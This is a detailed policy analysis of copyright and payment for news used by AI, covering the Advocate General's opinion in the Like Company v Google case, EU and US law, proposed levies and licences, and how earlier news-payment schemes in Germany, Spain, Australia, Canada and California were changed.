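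*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's main example. In July 2023 the site reported that the Hungarian singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. When a user later asked Gemini to summarise the article, it described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water, and mentioned critics who feared for the dolphins and the environment. None of this was in the article. The invented figures are also inconsistent, since a pool with those dimensions would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

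In April 2025 the Hungarian court sent four questions to the Court of Justice. Two were about whether chatbot answers can infringe the publishers' right. The other two were about whether training a model involves copying protected works and, if so, whether the mining exception allows it. The training questions mattered far more to the AI industry, but Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* called their connection to the facts of the case "spurious at best". The European Copyright Society, a group of independent academics, urged the judges to be cautious.

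At the hearing in March 2026, one judge asked whether Google accepted that a model may have memorised text. Google's lawyer conceded that nobody could rule this out completely but said there was no evidence that Gemini had reproduced specific articles in this case, Hong reported for Courthouse News.

### Why Szpunar would leave training alone

Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), the Spanish version of the CJEU's press release, he advised the judges not to answer the questions about training. He argued that nothing shows Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use the publishers' right covers.

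He then answers the questions anyway, for completeness. In Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, the headings set out the steps: training a model involves copying in the legal sense, but the mining exception permits it. Scholars had disagreed on the first step. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study that Google funded, argue that training as such is not copying because the model records statistical patterns and not the protected wording. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that it may well be. The choice determines what an opt-out is worth:

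| Legal view of training | Does a developer need permission? | What an opt-out achieves |
|---|---|---|
| It is not copying | No, at least for the training itself | Little, because the owner has no right to reserve |
| It is copying, and the mining exception covers it (Szpunar) | Only from owners who opted out | The developer needs a licence |
| It is copying, and the exception does not cover it | Always | Nothing, because the developer needs a licence anyway |

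In November 2025, a Munich court ruled on memorised text in a case that GEMA, a German music collecting society, had brought against OpenAI. It held that the exception for text and data mining did not cover song lyrics that a model had stored and could reproduce.

Szpunar also had to apply the "three-step test", which limits all copyright exceptions. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably harm its owner. He thinks training without payment passes. Yet according to Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, he accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. Publishers could fairly say that a rule which takes revenue from an existing market conflicts with normal exploitation. The best answer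 is probably that owners who want to sell licences can opt out first by reserving the right. That answer is weaker for owners whose work developers copied before anyone knew there was a right to reserve.

Szpunar warns that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional, and that he may refine them in later cases.

### When a chatbot's answer infringes

Szpunar considers retrieval an online use of a press publication, so the publishers' right applies to it. But the right protects only the way an article expresses the news. Anyone may repeat the facts, because the right is meant to protect the investment in producing a publication, not to give publishers a monopoly on the news. The US Supreme Court took nearly the opposite view in 1918, when it let the Associated Press stop competitors from taking fresh facts.

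He proposes these conditions:

- A chatbot infringes the right to control copying if it obtained an article unlawfully, in particular by getting round an effective technical barrier such as a paywall.
- It also infringes that right if its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original.
- It infringes the separate right to control making the article available to the public if the article's expression is systematically recognisable, to that degree, in its answers.
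- The provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them.

Suppose a newspaper spends six months discovering that a minister owns shares in a company bidding for a state contract. Under Szpunar's test, a chatbot could report the discovery in its own words as soon as the newspaper published it for free, and many readers would have no reason to open the article. The chatbot's answer could infringe if it followed the article's scenes, order and turns of phrase, even with every sentence reworded. The test therefore protects the writing much better than the investigation, which usually costs more.

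Bonadio and Guadamuz would protect publishers less. They think the right does not cover summaries that paraphrase an article within the limits of "very short extracts". Google also argued that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone have implicitly agreed to such uses. Szpunar rejects this, as the Brussels judges did in 2011 when Google made a similar argument about opt-out tags.

Like Company would probably lose on the example it gave. The site had no paywall for Google to bypass, and an answer full of invented details can hardly reproduce the article's expression. Szpunar also thinks Google seems to have taken appropriate measures against infringing answers, although the Hungarian court would have to decide that.

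According to Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026), a ruling against Google could force it to pay fees. It would be cheaper for Google to adjust Gemini to stick to facts and stay further from an article's wording. Google avoided Germany's 2013 right in much the same way, by showing less text.

The opinion does not bind the Court, and the judges have not ruled. In late November, Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation. The judgment may well be narrower than the opinion. In the Italian case earlier in 2026, Szpunar addressed how the publishers' right applies to social networks, but according to Wolters Kluwer's *Rebalancing imbalances in the Digital Economy*, the judges avoided the issue. If they accept the opinion's advice not to answer the training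 questions, developers will keep relying on the mining exception without a ruling from the EU's highest court that it covers them.

### Can publishers refuse?

Szpunar believes that these rules leave publishers "in a strong bargaining position". Chatbots need articles to answer questions about the news, and publishers can block bots or sue over recognisable answers. Thibault Schrepel, a competition law scholar, thinks the opinion's balance depends on this claim and that Szpunar gives the reason to doubt it. Eight points earlier, Szpunar notes that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so blocking them may affect how a site appears in search results. He mentions this to explain why leaving a website open to bots does not amount to consent.

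In economics, a party's bargaining strength depends on how much it loses if talks fail. Schrepel argues that a publisher that blocks Google's bots risks losing the search traffic that brings in most of its readers, while Google can base its answer on another publisher's article. He counts 34 points in the opinion that contain a claim about the market, 18 of them without a source. None of the 34 cites a competition authority, although five authorities have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020. Schrepel acknowledges that a claim can be right without a source and that several of these claims are standard.

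The strongest reply is that Szpunar was defining what publishers own, and that other rules can deal with unequal power. One example is supervised negotiation, which the judges accepted in the Italian case and Szpunar accepted in the Belgian one. A publisher can also sue over a recognisable answer without blocking anything. Schrepel's point about shared bots concerns Google, and a company without a dominant search engine cannot threaten a publisher with the loss of its Google traffic.

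The reply is convincing for most AI companies but weaker for Google, which is the defendant. Only some member states have supervised negotiations, and a publisher elsewhere that wants to keep its facts out of Gemini's answers can only block Google, which may reduce its readership. Not all competition lawyers think their field should handle these disputes either. ICLE, the think tank that promoted Colangelo's research, argues that competition law cannot guarantee payment whenever AI summaries reduce traffic, and that many such disputes "primarily concern copyright and licensing". Publishers could find that lawyers in each field refer them to the other.

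### Fair use in the United States

American law has neither a special right for publishers nor a mining exception, so judges decide case by case under fair use, a defence that weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. By mid-2025 two federal trial courts had accepted it for AI training, though on different grounds. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had shown too little harm to their market, and suggested that plaintiffs with better evidence would often win. Earlier in 2025 another court had rejected fair use for a legal research tool trained on a competitor's material. Trial-court rulings do not bind other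 courts, and Szpunar was still citing some of them in November 2026. Developers have less certainty in advance under the American approach, but judges can respond to new evidence of lost sales without waiting for a legislature, and owners do not lose a claim merely by failing to opt out.

### What the 2019 text closed off

The directive narrowed the choices of member states much more than those of the EU itself.

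| Option | For a member state | For EU legislators |
|---|---|---|
| Require permission before any training | Closed, because every state must provide the mining exception | Open, by amending the directive |
| Let owners refuse mining for research | Closed | Open |
| Force payment for chatbot answers under Article 15 even if the publisher would license for free | Closed by the reasoning of the May 2026 judgment | Open |
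| Supervise talks over chatbot answers | Open, if platforms may still decline to sign | Open |
| Tax AI companies and fund journalism | Not settled | Open |

This is lock-in for a country such as Hungary or Denmark, but for the EU as a whole the 2019 text only set a default. Owners can still opt out and sell licences, and legislators can change the rule, as some people are now asking them to do. Changing it would require a proposal from the Commission and agreement between the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments. Legislators might also have to revise the AI Act, which refers to the opt-out.

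It is hard to say whether a legislature starting from scratch would have chosen differently. Japan in 2018 and Singapore in 2021 passed broad copyright exceptions with no opt-out, so the EU was fairly generous to copyright owners by the standards of the time. Australia had no such exception when chatbots arrived, and its government ruled one out in October 2025. This suggests that timing mattered, because by then writers, musicians and publishers had a visible threat to organise against. But Australia also has few large AI developers to lobby for an exception, so timing may not fully explain the difference.

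EU legislators could have changed the default in 2023 and 2024, when they knew what chatbots could do, but they kept it. Liebowitz and Margolis would probably classify the 2019 choice as a second-degree error at worst, since hardly anyone could have foreseen the result. The 2024 decision is closer to a third-degree error, but only if a better rule was available, which some independent scholars doubt. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash ruling could push Europe towards a "licensing economy", in which foreign multinationals sell AI as a service and creators still lack a fair share of the revenue.

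Changing the default later would also favour the companies that acted first. A developer that had trained on Europe's newspapers for free would keep its model, while a newcomer would have to buy licences to catch up. Tullock's taxi permits work similarly, in that the first holders keep the gain and later entrants pay. The advantage would shrink as old models went out of date, because every developer needs new articles, but the early developers could use income from their existing models to pay for them.

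## Proposals to make AI companies pay, 2025 and 2026

Under the EU's 2019 copyright rules, an AI developer can train on a newspaper's articles for free unless the newspaper has opted out. In 2025 and 2026, legislators, governments, campaign groups and one large European AI developer proposed ways to change that. Most of the proposals also cover music, books and pictures, so news publishers would share the money with many other claimants.

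### The push for a new EU law

The European Parliament cannot introduce legislation, but it can press the Commission to do so. On 10 March 2026 it called for a European register of every copyrighted work used to train AI models and of the owners who had opted out, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament urges new rules to protect creative works from AI training* (2026). *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026) reports that Parliament also wanted a licensing framework with a formal role for collecting societies.

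The European Commission consulted rightholders, AI companies and collecting societies from 29 September to 3 November 2026, according to its *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*. The Commission wants creators to earn more and AI developers to get protected material more easily. Open Future, a digital policy group, argues in *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) that these aims conflict, because stricter opt-outs make data harder to get and broader exceptions leave owners unpaid. According to Cornelißen's *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (2026), the Commission's work programme schedules a package that touches on copyright for the second quarter of 2027.

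Culture ministers are pressing for a bill. Eight countries raised the issue of fair remuneration in May 2026 (Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration for AI*). By 20 November Germany had the support of 14 other countries, including France, Poland and Spain, according to Hesse (2026), in *KI und Urheberrecht*, though Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) gave a count of thirteen in December. Fifteen countries would be just enough for a qualified majority if they also held 65% of the EU's population. But a government that asks for a bill is not committed to supporting any particular one. When 15 culture ministries made a similar appeal in 2025, Bertuzzi (2025), in *Call to safeguard copyright in AI development backed by most EU countries*, expected economy ministries to disagree.

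The proposals fall into four designs:

| | Licence after an opt-out | Statutory licence for training | Levy on AI revenue | Payment for outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers payment | A developer wants a work whose owner opted out | Training on protected works | Selling access in the EU to a model trained on public content | Generating content that competes with human work |
| Who pays | That developer | All commercial developers | All companies that sell such access | Providers of generative AI services |
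| Who sets the price | The two parties | An independent authority | The law, as a percentage of EU revenue | Undecided |
| Who receives | Whoever owns the rights | Creators, from a common pool | Rightholders, authors, libraries and public media | Owners who allow free training |
| Who may opt out | Any owner | Nobody | Owners who put content behind a paywall or similar barrier | Any owner |

### Individual licences

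EU law already provides for individual licensing. A copyright owner who opts out can sell permission at whatever price a developer will pay. Robert Staats, a board member of VG WORT, a German collecting society for authors and publishers, predicts in an article for the society that opting out will become routine in most artistic fields.

*The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament (Peukert, 2025), reports that by September 2025 AI developers had signed deals worth at least $300 million with news publishers, scientific publishers and book authors. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books was five times as large, so the threat of damages has so far brought copyright owners more money than licensing.

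Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) reports that large AI companies sign confidential contracts with well-known publishers, often the ones most able to sue. More than a dozen middlemen, such as TollBit and Cloudflare, block bots or sell access by the page. Local newspapers, publishers in smaller languages and individual journalists are almost absent from the market. The commentary draws on a report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

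A contract doesn't seem to protect a publisher's traffic for long. Publishers with deals at first received more clicks from AI services than other publishers, but by the end of 2025 the advantage had almost disappeared as click-through rates fell sixfold, according to Brookings. Peukert cites an early study he co-wrote, which found that overall traffic to American news outlets stayed stable after Google introduced AI Overviews, compared with outlets in the EU, where the feature was not yet available. Both findings can be true, because a collapse in clicks from chatbots has little effect on a site's total visits if those clicks were few to begin with.

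Individual licensing has the same weakness as Germany's 2013 right, because a developer that dislikes one publisher's price can turn to another. It also resembles the Australian deals of 2021, in which the platforms chose whom to pay. Its advantage is that contracts expire, so it creates no permanent entitlement. The middlemen who arrange licences are a new interest group, and they would probably oppose a statutory licence because it would remove much of their business.

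Some authors' groups want to give copyright owners more bargaining power. Initiative Urheberrecht's *Leitplanken für generative KI* (2026), a submission to the German parliament from an umbrella group of authors' organisations, asks for an opt-in rule. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would let owners forbid the use of their works in training and require commercial developers to pay for the works they use. Owners could negotiate alone or through a collecting society, and the price would depend partly on the developer's size. The bill then went to the lower house, where a special committee took it up in 2025.

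### A statutory licence for training

Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, uses a formal model to recommend a statutory licence, under which developers may train on everything and must pay a royalty that an authority sets. Copyright owners cannot refuse or negotiate. A separate legal study for the European Parliament by Lucchi also favoured compulsory payment through collecting societies.

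Peukert starts from the claim that copyright exists to encourage new work. Paying for articles that already exist cannot produce any more of them, so the aim should be to keep new work coming. In his model the value of AI to users is

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

where D is the stock of existing works and σ is the share of them that developers may use. The exponent γ measures how much it hurts when works are missing. μ is the amount of new work divided by the amount needed to keep the stock from going stale, up to a maximum of 1, and m measures how much freshness matters. Suppose a tenth of all works are missing, γ is 2, new work runs at 80% of the level needed and m is 0.5. Then σ^γ is 0.81 and μ^m is about 0.89, so AI is worth about 72% of what it could be.

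A royalty on AI sales goes into a pool, collecting societies deduct their costs, and the rest pays creators to produce more. The best royalty is the smallest one that brings μ back to 1, because a higher royalty makes AI more expensive without making it better.

Peukert then puts numbers into the model, presenting them as illustrations, not policy advice. Total welfare is what users, AI firms and creators gain, minus the cost of administration and of the extra creative work.

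| Regime | Total welfare ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|
| Statutory licence at the best royalty | 98.8 |
| Licensing market, equal bargaining power | 84.6 |
| Free use, no opt-out | 79.8 |
| Free use with an opt-out, as in the EU | 73.9 |
| Licensing market, price that suits creators best | 63.6 |

Users receive $96.7 billion of the $98.8 billion under the statutory licence. Creators receive about $2.2 billion, which leaves them only $3 million better off in total after the cost of the extra work. In the licensing market with equal bargaining power, creators would be $32.2 billion better off, but users would lose nearly $42 billion. The current EU rule comes out worse than plain free use because owners withdraw their works and nobody pays for new ones.

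The ranking depends on some assumptions that favour it. Peukert sets the royalty under an opt-out at zero, although owners who opt out can sell licences, and some do. Allowing for those sales would improve the result for the EU's present rule, perhaps considerably. The model also treats money that moves from users to creators as neutral, so it does not address whether authors are owed payment for past use.

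By Peukert's formulas, the best royalty takes about half of AI firms' sales, with $2.2 billion going to creators and $2.3 billion staying with the firms. Peukert calls this royalty "modest", but it is modest only relative to the benefit to users, who the calibration assumes gain vastly more from AI than they pay for it. If sales grew tenfold and the cost of sustaining new work did not change, the same $2.2 billion would be about 5% of sales.

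The evidence that creators cut back comes mostly from four studies of stock-photo platforms. In one, contributors uploaded about 20% less after Unsplash released images for commercial AI use, and the other three found effects of similar size. Amateur photographers may react differently from newspapers with paid staff. But news does fit the model in another way, because it goes out of date faster than almost anything else that AI developers copy.

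An Indian proposal came close to the same design. In December 2025 a committee set up by the commerce ministry proposed letting AI developers train on any work they had obtained lawfully, without giving owners a right to refuse. Developers would pay a share of their revenue to a single new collecting body, and a government-appointed committee would set the rate. Nasscom, the technology industry's association, dissented and asked for an exception for text and data mining with an opt-out, roughly what the EU has now. The ministry then invited public comments.

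When Spain passed a similarly compulsory law in 2014, Google closed Google News there, a service that earned it nothing. Leaving Europe would cost an AI company much more, because it would lose paying customers, though it could still delay releasing its best models there. A statutory licence would also stop copyright owners from undercutting one another. But it would need an authority to set the rate and a collecting society to distribute the money, and anyone who has ever published something might be able to claim a share.

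### A levy on AI revenue

Mistral, the French AI developer, called for a European content levy in 2026. Open Future worked out a more detailed version in November after consulting Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, though it takes sole responsibility for the result. The mechanism has these parts:

- A company pays when it sells access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content, wherever it is based and wherever the training took place.
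- It pays a percentage of its EU revenue from model access into a single EU fund.
- In return, owners can no longer opt out of training on content that is open to everyone. Content behind a paywall stays outside the scheme, and its owner can license it.
- Owners cannot waive their claim and must collect it through collecting societies.
- Most of the money goes to rightholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed part goes to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters.

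Research is exempt, and so are open-source models until someone sells access to them. Open Future has not set the percentage or the size of the shares.

Mistral's support for the levy makes commercial sense. A percentage of EU revenue would cost a small developer little, while clearing rights one by one takes money and lawyers, which OpenAI and Google have in abundance. The levy would also end the risk of lawsuits over opt-outs.

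The proposal has two drawbacks for news publishers. A free news site would lose its right to refuse the use of its articles for AI training, in return for a small share of a very large pool. The proposal also does not cover chatbot answers that draw on current articles, which are probably a more valuable use of most newspapers' work than training. Publishers would have to keep bargaining over those answers on their own, under the unsettled rules of the publishers' right.

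Australia's levy also applies regardless of what content a platform carries, and excludes companies whose main product is a chatbot. But its offsets give each publisher a reason to sign a contract at the others' expense. Open Future's levy has no offset, so a developer would save no money by signing a contract with one publisher. American companies would still pay most of the levy, and the US government would probably object, as it did to Australia's.

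A right to payment that the law grants to every rightholder, and that nobody can waive, is close to property, so repealing it could bring demands for compensation. Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, instead proposes in *Key Issues* (2026) a levy that pays into a general fund for open information "(levy, no remuneration right)". A legislature could cut such a fund like any other spending, which makes the policy easier to correct but riskier for those who rely on the money.

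### Germany's payment for outputs

The German government wants to tie payment to what AI produces. It proposed this in its response to the Commission's consultation, which the news agency dpa reported on 27 November 2026. The government had not published the response by 28 November, so its contents are known from dpa's report and a speech by the justice minister, Stefanie Hubig.

AI providers would pay when their systems generate text, music or video that competes with human work, even if no particular work is recognisable in the result. Collecting societies would pass the money on only to owners who let developers train on their works for free. Schwarzkopp (2026) adds in *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten* that owners who refuse could keep negotiating their own licences, as Warner Music and Universal Music have done with AI music services.

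Hubig's reason is jurisdiction. Owners who sue usually have to show that a developer trained on their work, which is hard unless the work appears in an answer. Even then, the training may have happened in another country. According to Cornelißen, Hubig pointed to the music society GEMA's suit against the AI music company Suno, in which a Munich court applied American law to training in the United States. EU law applies to generating a song in the EU, wherever the training took place.

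The design changes the incentive that ruined the German publishers' right. If 100 equal owners share €90 million, each receives €0.9 million. If 40 leave to negotiate alone and the provider still owes €90 million, the remaining 60 receive €1.5 million each. Owners who leave therefore help those who stay, whereas in 2014 each free licence hurt the publishers that refused to grant one. Large owners would probably leave and small ones stay. The provider would then pay for licences on top of the levy, unless legislators added an offset like Australia's.

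Nobody has proposed a rate or defined "competes". Cornelißen notes that computer code is a harder case than an advertising text or a picture. A definition that covered code would bring in far more revenue, but it would also lead software companies to oppose the scheme.

For the press, the government asks only for a review of gaps in EU copyright law and of whether publishers can enforce their existing right. It also warns that new rules could make AI models more expensive or less available.

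Collecting societies would manage the money and deduct their costs from it. Staats had sketched a similar payment in November 2025, as a personal opinion, and GEMA told the German parliament in February 2026 that a payment scheme should include outputs. Cornelißen finds no proof that the government took the idea from Staats or GEMA. The societies have also prepared for other outcomes. LG München I's *Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (2026), a judgment of Munich's regional court, quotes contract terms under which composers and music publishers give their society exclusive rights over AI training and AI output. German legislators created work for VG Media in 2013, whereas for AI the societies already exist, hold rights and have a preferred design. Schlinger (2026) reports in *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung* that they welcomed the ministers'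 appeal.

### Whether the money reaches creators

Supporters of all four designs appeal to creators' interests, but the money often goes to others. Elena Izyumenko, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, examined this in an October 2026 paper, summarised in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026). The Parliament's March resolution had called AI companies' copying a clear violation of "creators' fundamental rights". Izyumenko replies that authors commonly transfer their rights to publishers, record labels and film studios, so stronger copyright can raise those companies' income without raising authors' earnings.

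Two human rights get confused here. The right to property protects whoever owns the copyright, including a company, while the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects the moral and material interests of "the author". A payment that goes only to the publisher may satisfy the property right without protecting the author's interests. Izyumenko also considers a general AI levy for culture and a residual right that would guarantee each creator some payment, and finds weaknesses in both.

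This is a legal argument and does not measure where the fees go. Evidence from news supports it, since journalists' legal share of the European publishers' right is as low as 2–5% in Italy. Peukert also lists capture of the money by intermediaries as an obstacle to licensing, because money that stays with a publisher does less to encourage new writing.

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the sharing rule. Suppose AI companies earn €10 billion a year in the EU and pay a 1% levy, which raises €100 million. Collecting societies keep 10% for their costs and share out the remaining €90 million. Of 500,000 authors, 300,000 have signed their rights over to companies. Twenty large companies own 60% of the works, 5,000 small ones own 25%, and the other 200,000 authors own 15%.

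| Yearly payment (illustrative) | Money follows the rights | Equal share for every author |
|---|---|---|
| Each large company | €2.7 million | 0 |
| Each small company | €4,500 | 0 |
| Each author who kept the rights | €67.50 | €180 |
| Each author who signed them over | 0 | €180 |

Suppose a later government proposed to halve the levy. If the money is shared out according to who holds the rights, each large company would lose €1.35 million a year, enough to pay for several lobbyists. Under equal shares, each author would lose €90, and few people would give up a day's work to save that, so authors' unions and the collecting societies would have to defend the scheme for them. The societies themselves would lose €5 million a year under either rule.

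Tullock's trap also works differently under the two rules. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent income of €2.7 million a year adds €54 million to a company's value, so a later buyer of the company would be in the same position as the taxi-permit buyer. Nobody can buy an author's claim under an equal-share rule unless the law lets authors sell it.

The effect of a compromise like Open Future's guaranteed share depends on the percentage. If companies had to pass on 5%, the top of the Italian range, authors who signed over their rights would each get €12.75 a year. Even €180 is too little to make most people write more. By Peukert's reasoning, a levy this small would raise users' costs without sustaining the supply of new work.

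### Acting now or waiting

Translators, writers and designers on freelance platforms have lost work since generative AI arrived, according to research that Peukert reviews. A law that the Commission proposes in mid-2027 would still need approval from the Parliament and member states' governments, and few illustrators can wait that long for income. Brookings warns that the terms of today's private contracts "will be difficult to dislodge once they're normalized". Publishers who accept these terms may also give up claims that courts have not yet decided.

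One reason to wait is that the EU's highest court has not yet ruled in the case on which Szpunar gave an opinion on 3 November. If the judges decide that the mining exception does not cover training, copyright owners would have something much more valuable to sell, and a levy that replaced their right to refuse could be a bad deal for them. Legislators also lack basic facts. Peukert admits that nobody can yet measure well how much extra data adds to the value of AI, how fast that value fades or how much it costs to encourage more creative work. Reporting duties for AI companies could supply some of this information without setting a price.

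Given this uncertainty, Peukert advises setting the royalty slightly too high. In his model, a small excess does little harm, though doubling the excess roughly quadruples the harm, while any shortfall immediately reduces the supply of new work. The advice holds if an authority can later lower a rate that proves excessive. Australia's experience suggests this would be difficult, since both major parties there treated payments under the old code as the minimum for the levy. A royalty set too low would probably be easier to correct, because fewer people would defend it and many would ask for more.

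## Which institutional features allowed a change of course

Peukert advises setting an AI royalty slightly too high, but this is safe only if someone can lower it later. Legislatures have had up to 13 years to adjust their rules on paying for news, and the table compares how seven schemes changed.

| Scheme | Legal form | Platform's way out | Could publishers waive payment? | Who could change or suspend it | Review or end date | What changed | Time taken |
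|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2013 | Exclusive right | Show less text, or get a free licence | Yes | Parliament; courts could refuse to apply it | None | The EU right replaced it | 8 years |
| Spain, 2014 | Compulsory payment | Close the news service | No | Parliament | None | Publishers may negotiate or charge nothing | 7 years |
| EU, 2019 | Exclusive right | Show less text | Yes | EU legislators; countries can only add rules | Review from June 2026 | Some countries added bargaining rules | 1–3 years |
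| Australia, 2021 | Bargaining code | Sign enough deals, or drop news | Yes | Parliament; the treasurer, through designation | Review after one year | Parliament added a levy | 5½ years |
| Canada, 2023 | Bargaining law | Win an exemption, or drop news | Yes | Parliament; the government, through regulations; the CRTC, through exemptions | Yearly audit; review by mid-2028 | Google pays a fixed sum instead of bargaining | 5 months to settle |
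| California, 2024 | Agreement and yearly budget | Stop paying | Yes | Governor and legislature, every year | Five-year plan | The state cut its first payment, then funded two more years | 1–2 years |
| Australia, 2026 | Levy with offsets | Sign deals | Yes | Parliament | Independent review | Nothing yet | None |

Only Australia's Parliament rewrote its scheme because of how it had worked. Germany and Spain acted under an EU deadline, Canada changed the effect of its Act without amending the text, and California's payments varied with the condition of its budget.

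### Checks from outside the legislature

The EU requires governments to submit drafts of laws like the one that created Germany's 2013 publishers' right, so that problems can be found before the laws take effect. If Germany had submitted its draft, the vote would have had to wait three months while the Commission and other governments commented. Because Germany skipped that step, the missing notification was challenged only in a lawsuit, and the EU court did not rule on it until the law had been in force for six years. The rule covers only procedure. Notification would have let VG Media's claim proceed, but publishers could still have licensed their work for free.

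Courts have mostly narrowed schemes or delayed them. Judges in Lazio suspended Italy's pricing rules, a higher Italian court restored them three months later, and the EU court set limits on them in 2026. None of these courts had to decide whether the payments supported journalism, and the litigation delayed the first large awards that could have shown whether they did.

The EU legislature was the only outside body that removed a failed national scheme. Its 2019 directive replaced the German and Spanish laws with an EU-wide version of the German right, which national parliaments cannot repeal. Moving a decision to a higher legislature therefore makes it easier for a country to get out of its own failed law, but harder to undo a law that fails across all member states.

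### Discretion and audits

Ministers and regulators with discretionary powers moved fastest. The Canadian government settled with Google five months after Parliament passed the Online News Act, because it could still write the regulations. Australia's treasurer never designated a platform, so the government had no formal decision to reverse when the deals began to lapse. But the power to designate was of little use against Meta once it was willing to drop news.

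Discretion also lets a government change what a law does without explaining itself. In January 2026 the Canadian heritage minister's office told The Logic (2026) that it had "no intention" of changing the Act or its regulations, but two unnamed sources told the outlet that officials were discussing changes with Meta. By April, Meta had signalled that it might join the Act's framework, according to Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. It wanted an exemption and legal clarity about using news in its AI products. The written test for exemptions limits what ministers can concede, because the CRTC must find that a platform's agreements compensate publishers fairly. Australia's treasurer faced no comparable test when judging whether the platforms had signed enough deals.

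Canada's Act is the only scheme in the table that requires a yearly independent audit. The CRTC reported that the first auditor thought it premature to analyse the Act's effects. The second auditor found that newsrooms had received money before anyone checked their claims, but could not determine whether the money kept reporters employed. So far, the audits have been more useful for supervising the fund than for judging the policy.

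Australia had less information to work with because its contracts are secret. Senators debating the levy's rate relied on press estimates of what platforms had paid under the old code. The government had published a draft of the levy, but UTS notes that nobody outside government saw the bill to distribute the proceeds until August 2026, the month Parliament passed it. Publishing the yearly total of payments under the code would have given both sides a firmer starting point without revealing any individual contract.

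### Waivers, property and budgets

Colangelo contrasts Germany, where publishers could negotiate freely, with Spain, where they had to charge. The Spanish law failed much more visibly, because it drove Google News out of the country, while the German right earned publishers almost nothing. Yet Spain took seven years to correct its law, only one year less than Germany.

Inertia explains the delay in Spain better than theories that laws persist because their beneficiaries defend them, since the payment brought in little for anyone to defend. Spain held four general elections between 2015 and 2019, and from 2016 its governments knew that an EU directive might soon replace the law. They therefore had good reason to wait rather than rewrite it twice.

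The legal form matters more where money is actually paid. A legislature may owe compensation for taking away an exclusive right, but it can cut a budget line in any year, as California did with its first payment, so it is risky for a newsroom to use the money to hire staff. Canadian film and music producers face a similar risk after the government promised them public money in place of payments by streaming services. According to Geist, the November budget includes the C$600 million for only one year.

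Governments face fewer legal than political obstacles to cutting budget lines. Journalism subsidies have grown in both California and Canada since 2024, although nobody had a legal right to them.

### Pressure from trading partners

Canada's talks with the United States collapsed in August 2026, and American tariffs of 50% took effect on billions of dollars' worth of Canadian goods. In *Culture Off the Table*, Geist (2026) cites a Toronto Star report that publishers had been advised to prepare for the end of the Online News Act, and infers that Ottawa had been ready to repeal it. Geist is a long-standing critic of the Act, and the government had denied planning to repeal it, but Canada had already given up its digital services tax and promised to undo the streaming payments.

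Geist also suggests that Canada would trade away payments that foreign companies have to make, but not its power to decide how services promote Canadian and French-language work. If that is right, payment laws are among the first things a government offers in trade talks, because their benefits go to one industry while tariffs hurt many others.

Trade pressure can change a law much faster than courts or reviews can. But it depends on who pays and which government objects, regardless of whether the scheme works. Canada's Online News Act is still in force partly because negotiators disagreed over other subjects, including French-language content. Before they had any results to learn from, Indonesia and Malaysia promised the United States that they would not use certain options.

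### Correction or retreat

A change to a scheme is a correction if it responds to how the scheme has worked and would make sense even if nobody were threatening the legislature. Australia's levy mostly meets this test, because evidence of how the code had worked influenced the levy's design. According to MLex's *News media bargaining incentive passes Australian parliament* (2026), ministers said the levy closed the loophole that let a platform escape the code by withdrawing news. That loophole would have been a flaw whoever lobbied for the change. But lobbying influenced the amounts in the Act, which large publishers and the opposition bargained over until days before the vote.

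Canada's settlement with Google was closer to a retreat than a correction. Google had threatened to drop news, and ministers agreed a price well below their own officials' estimate before anyone had assessed what news was worth to the company. The terms reported for Meta in November 2026 would have been a clearer retreat, exempting the company without payment while trade talks were at stake. California's lawmakers abandoned their bill before it had any results, so they had nothing to correct.

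It is hard to separate a government's response to evidence from its response to pressure, because a platform's refusal to carry news is both a threat and a piece of evidence. Facebook's block in Australia in 2021 lasted only about a week, so it was weak evidence of how much the company needed news. Meta's block in Canada has lasted more than three years, with no visible loss of users in its first weeks. Blocking news for that long would be expensive if news mattered much to the business. A Canadian government that lowered its estimate of what Meta should pay would therefore be responding to evidence, even though Meta produced that evidence to put pressure on it.

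### A licence that Congress kept renewing

The news schemes offer little evidence about expiry dates, because none of the payment laws has one. Two older American transfers offer more.

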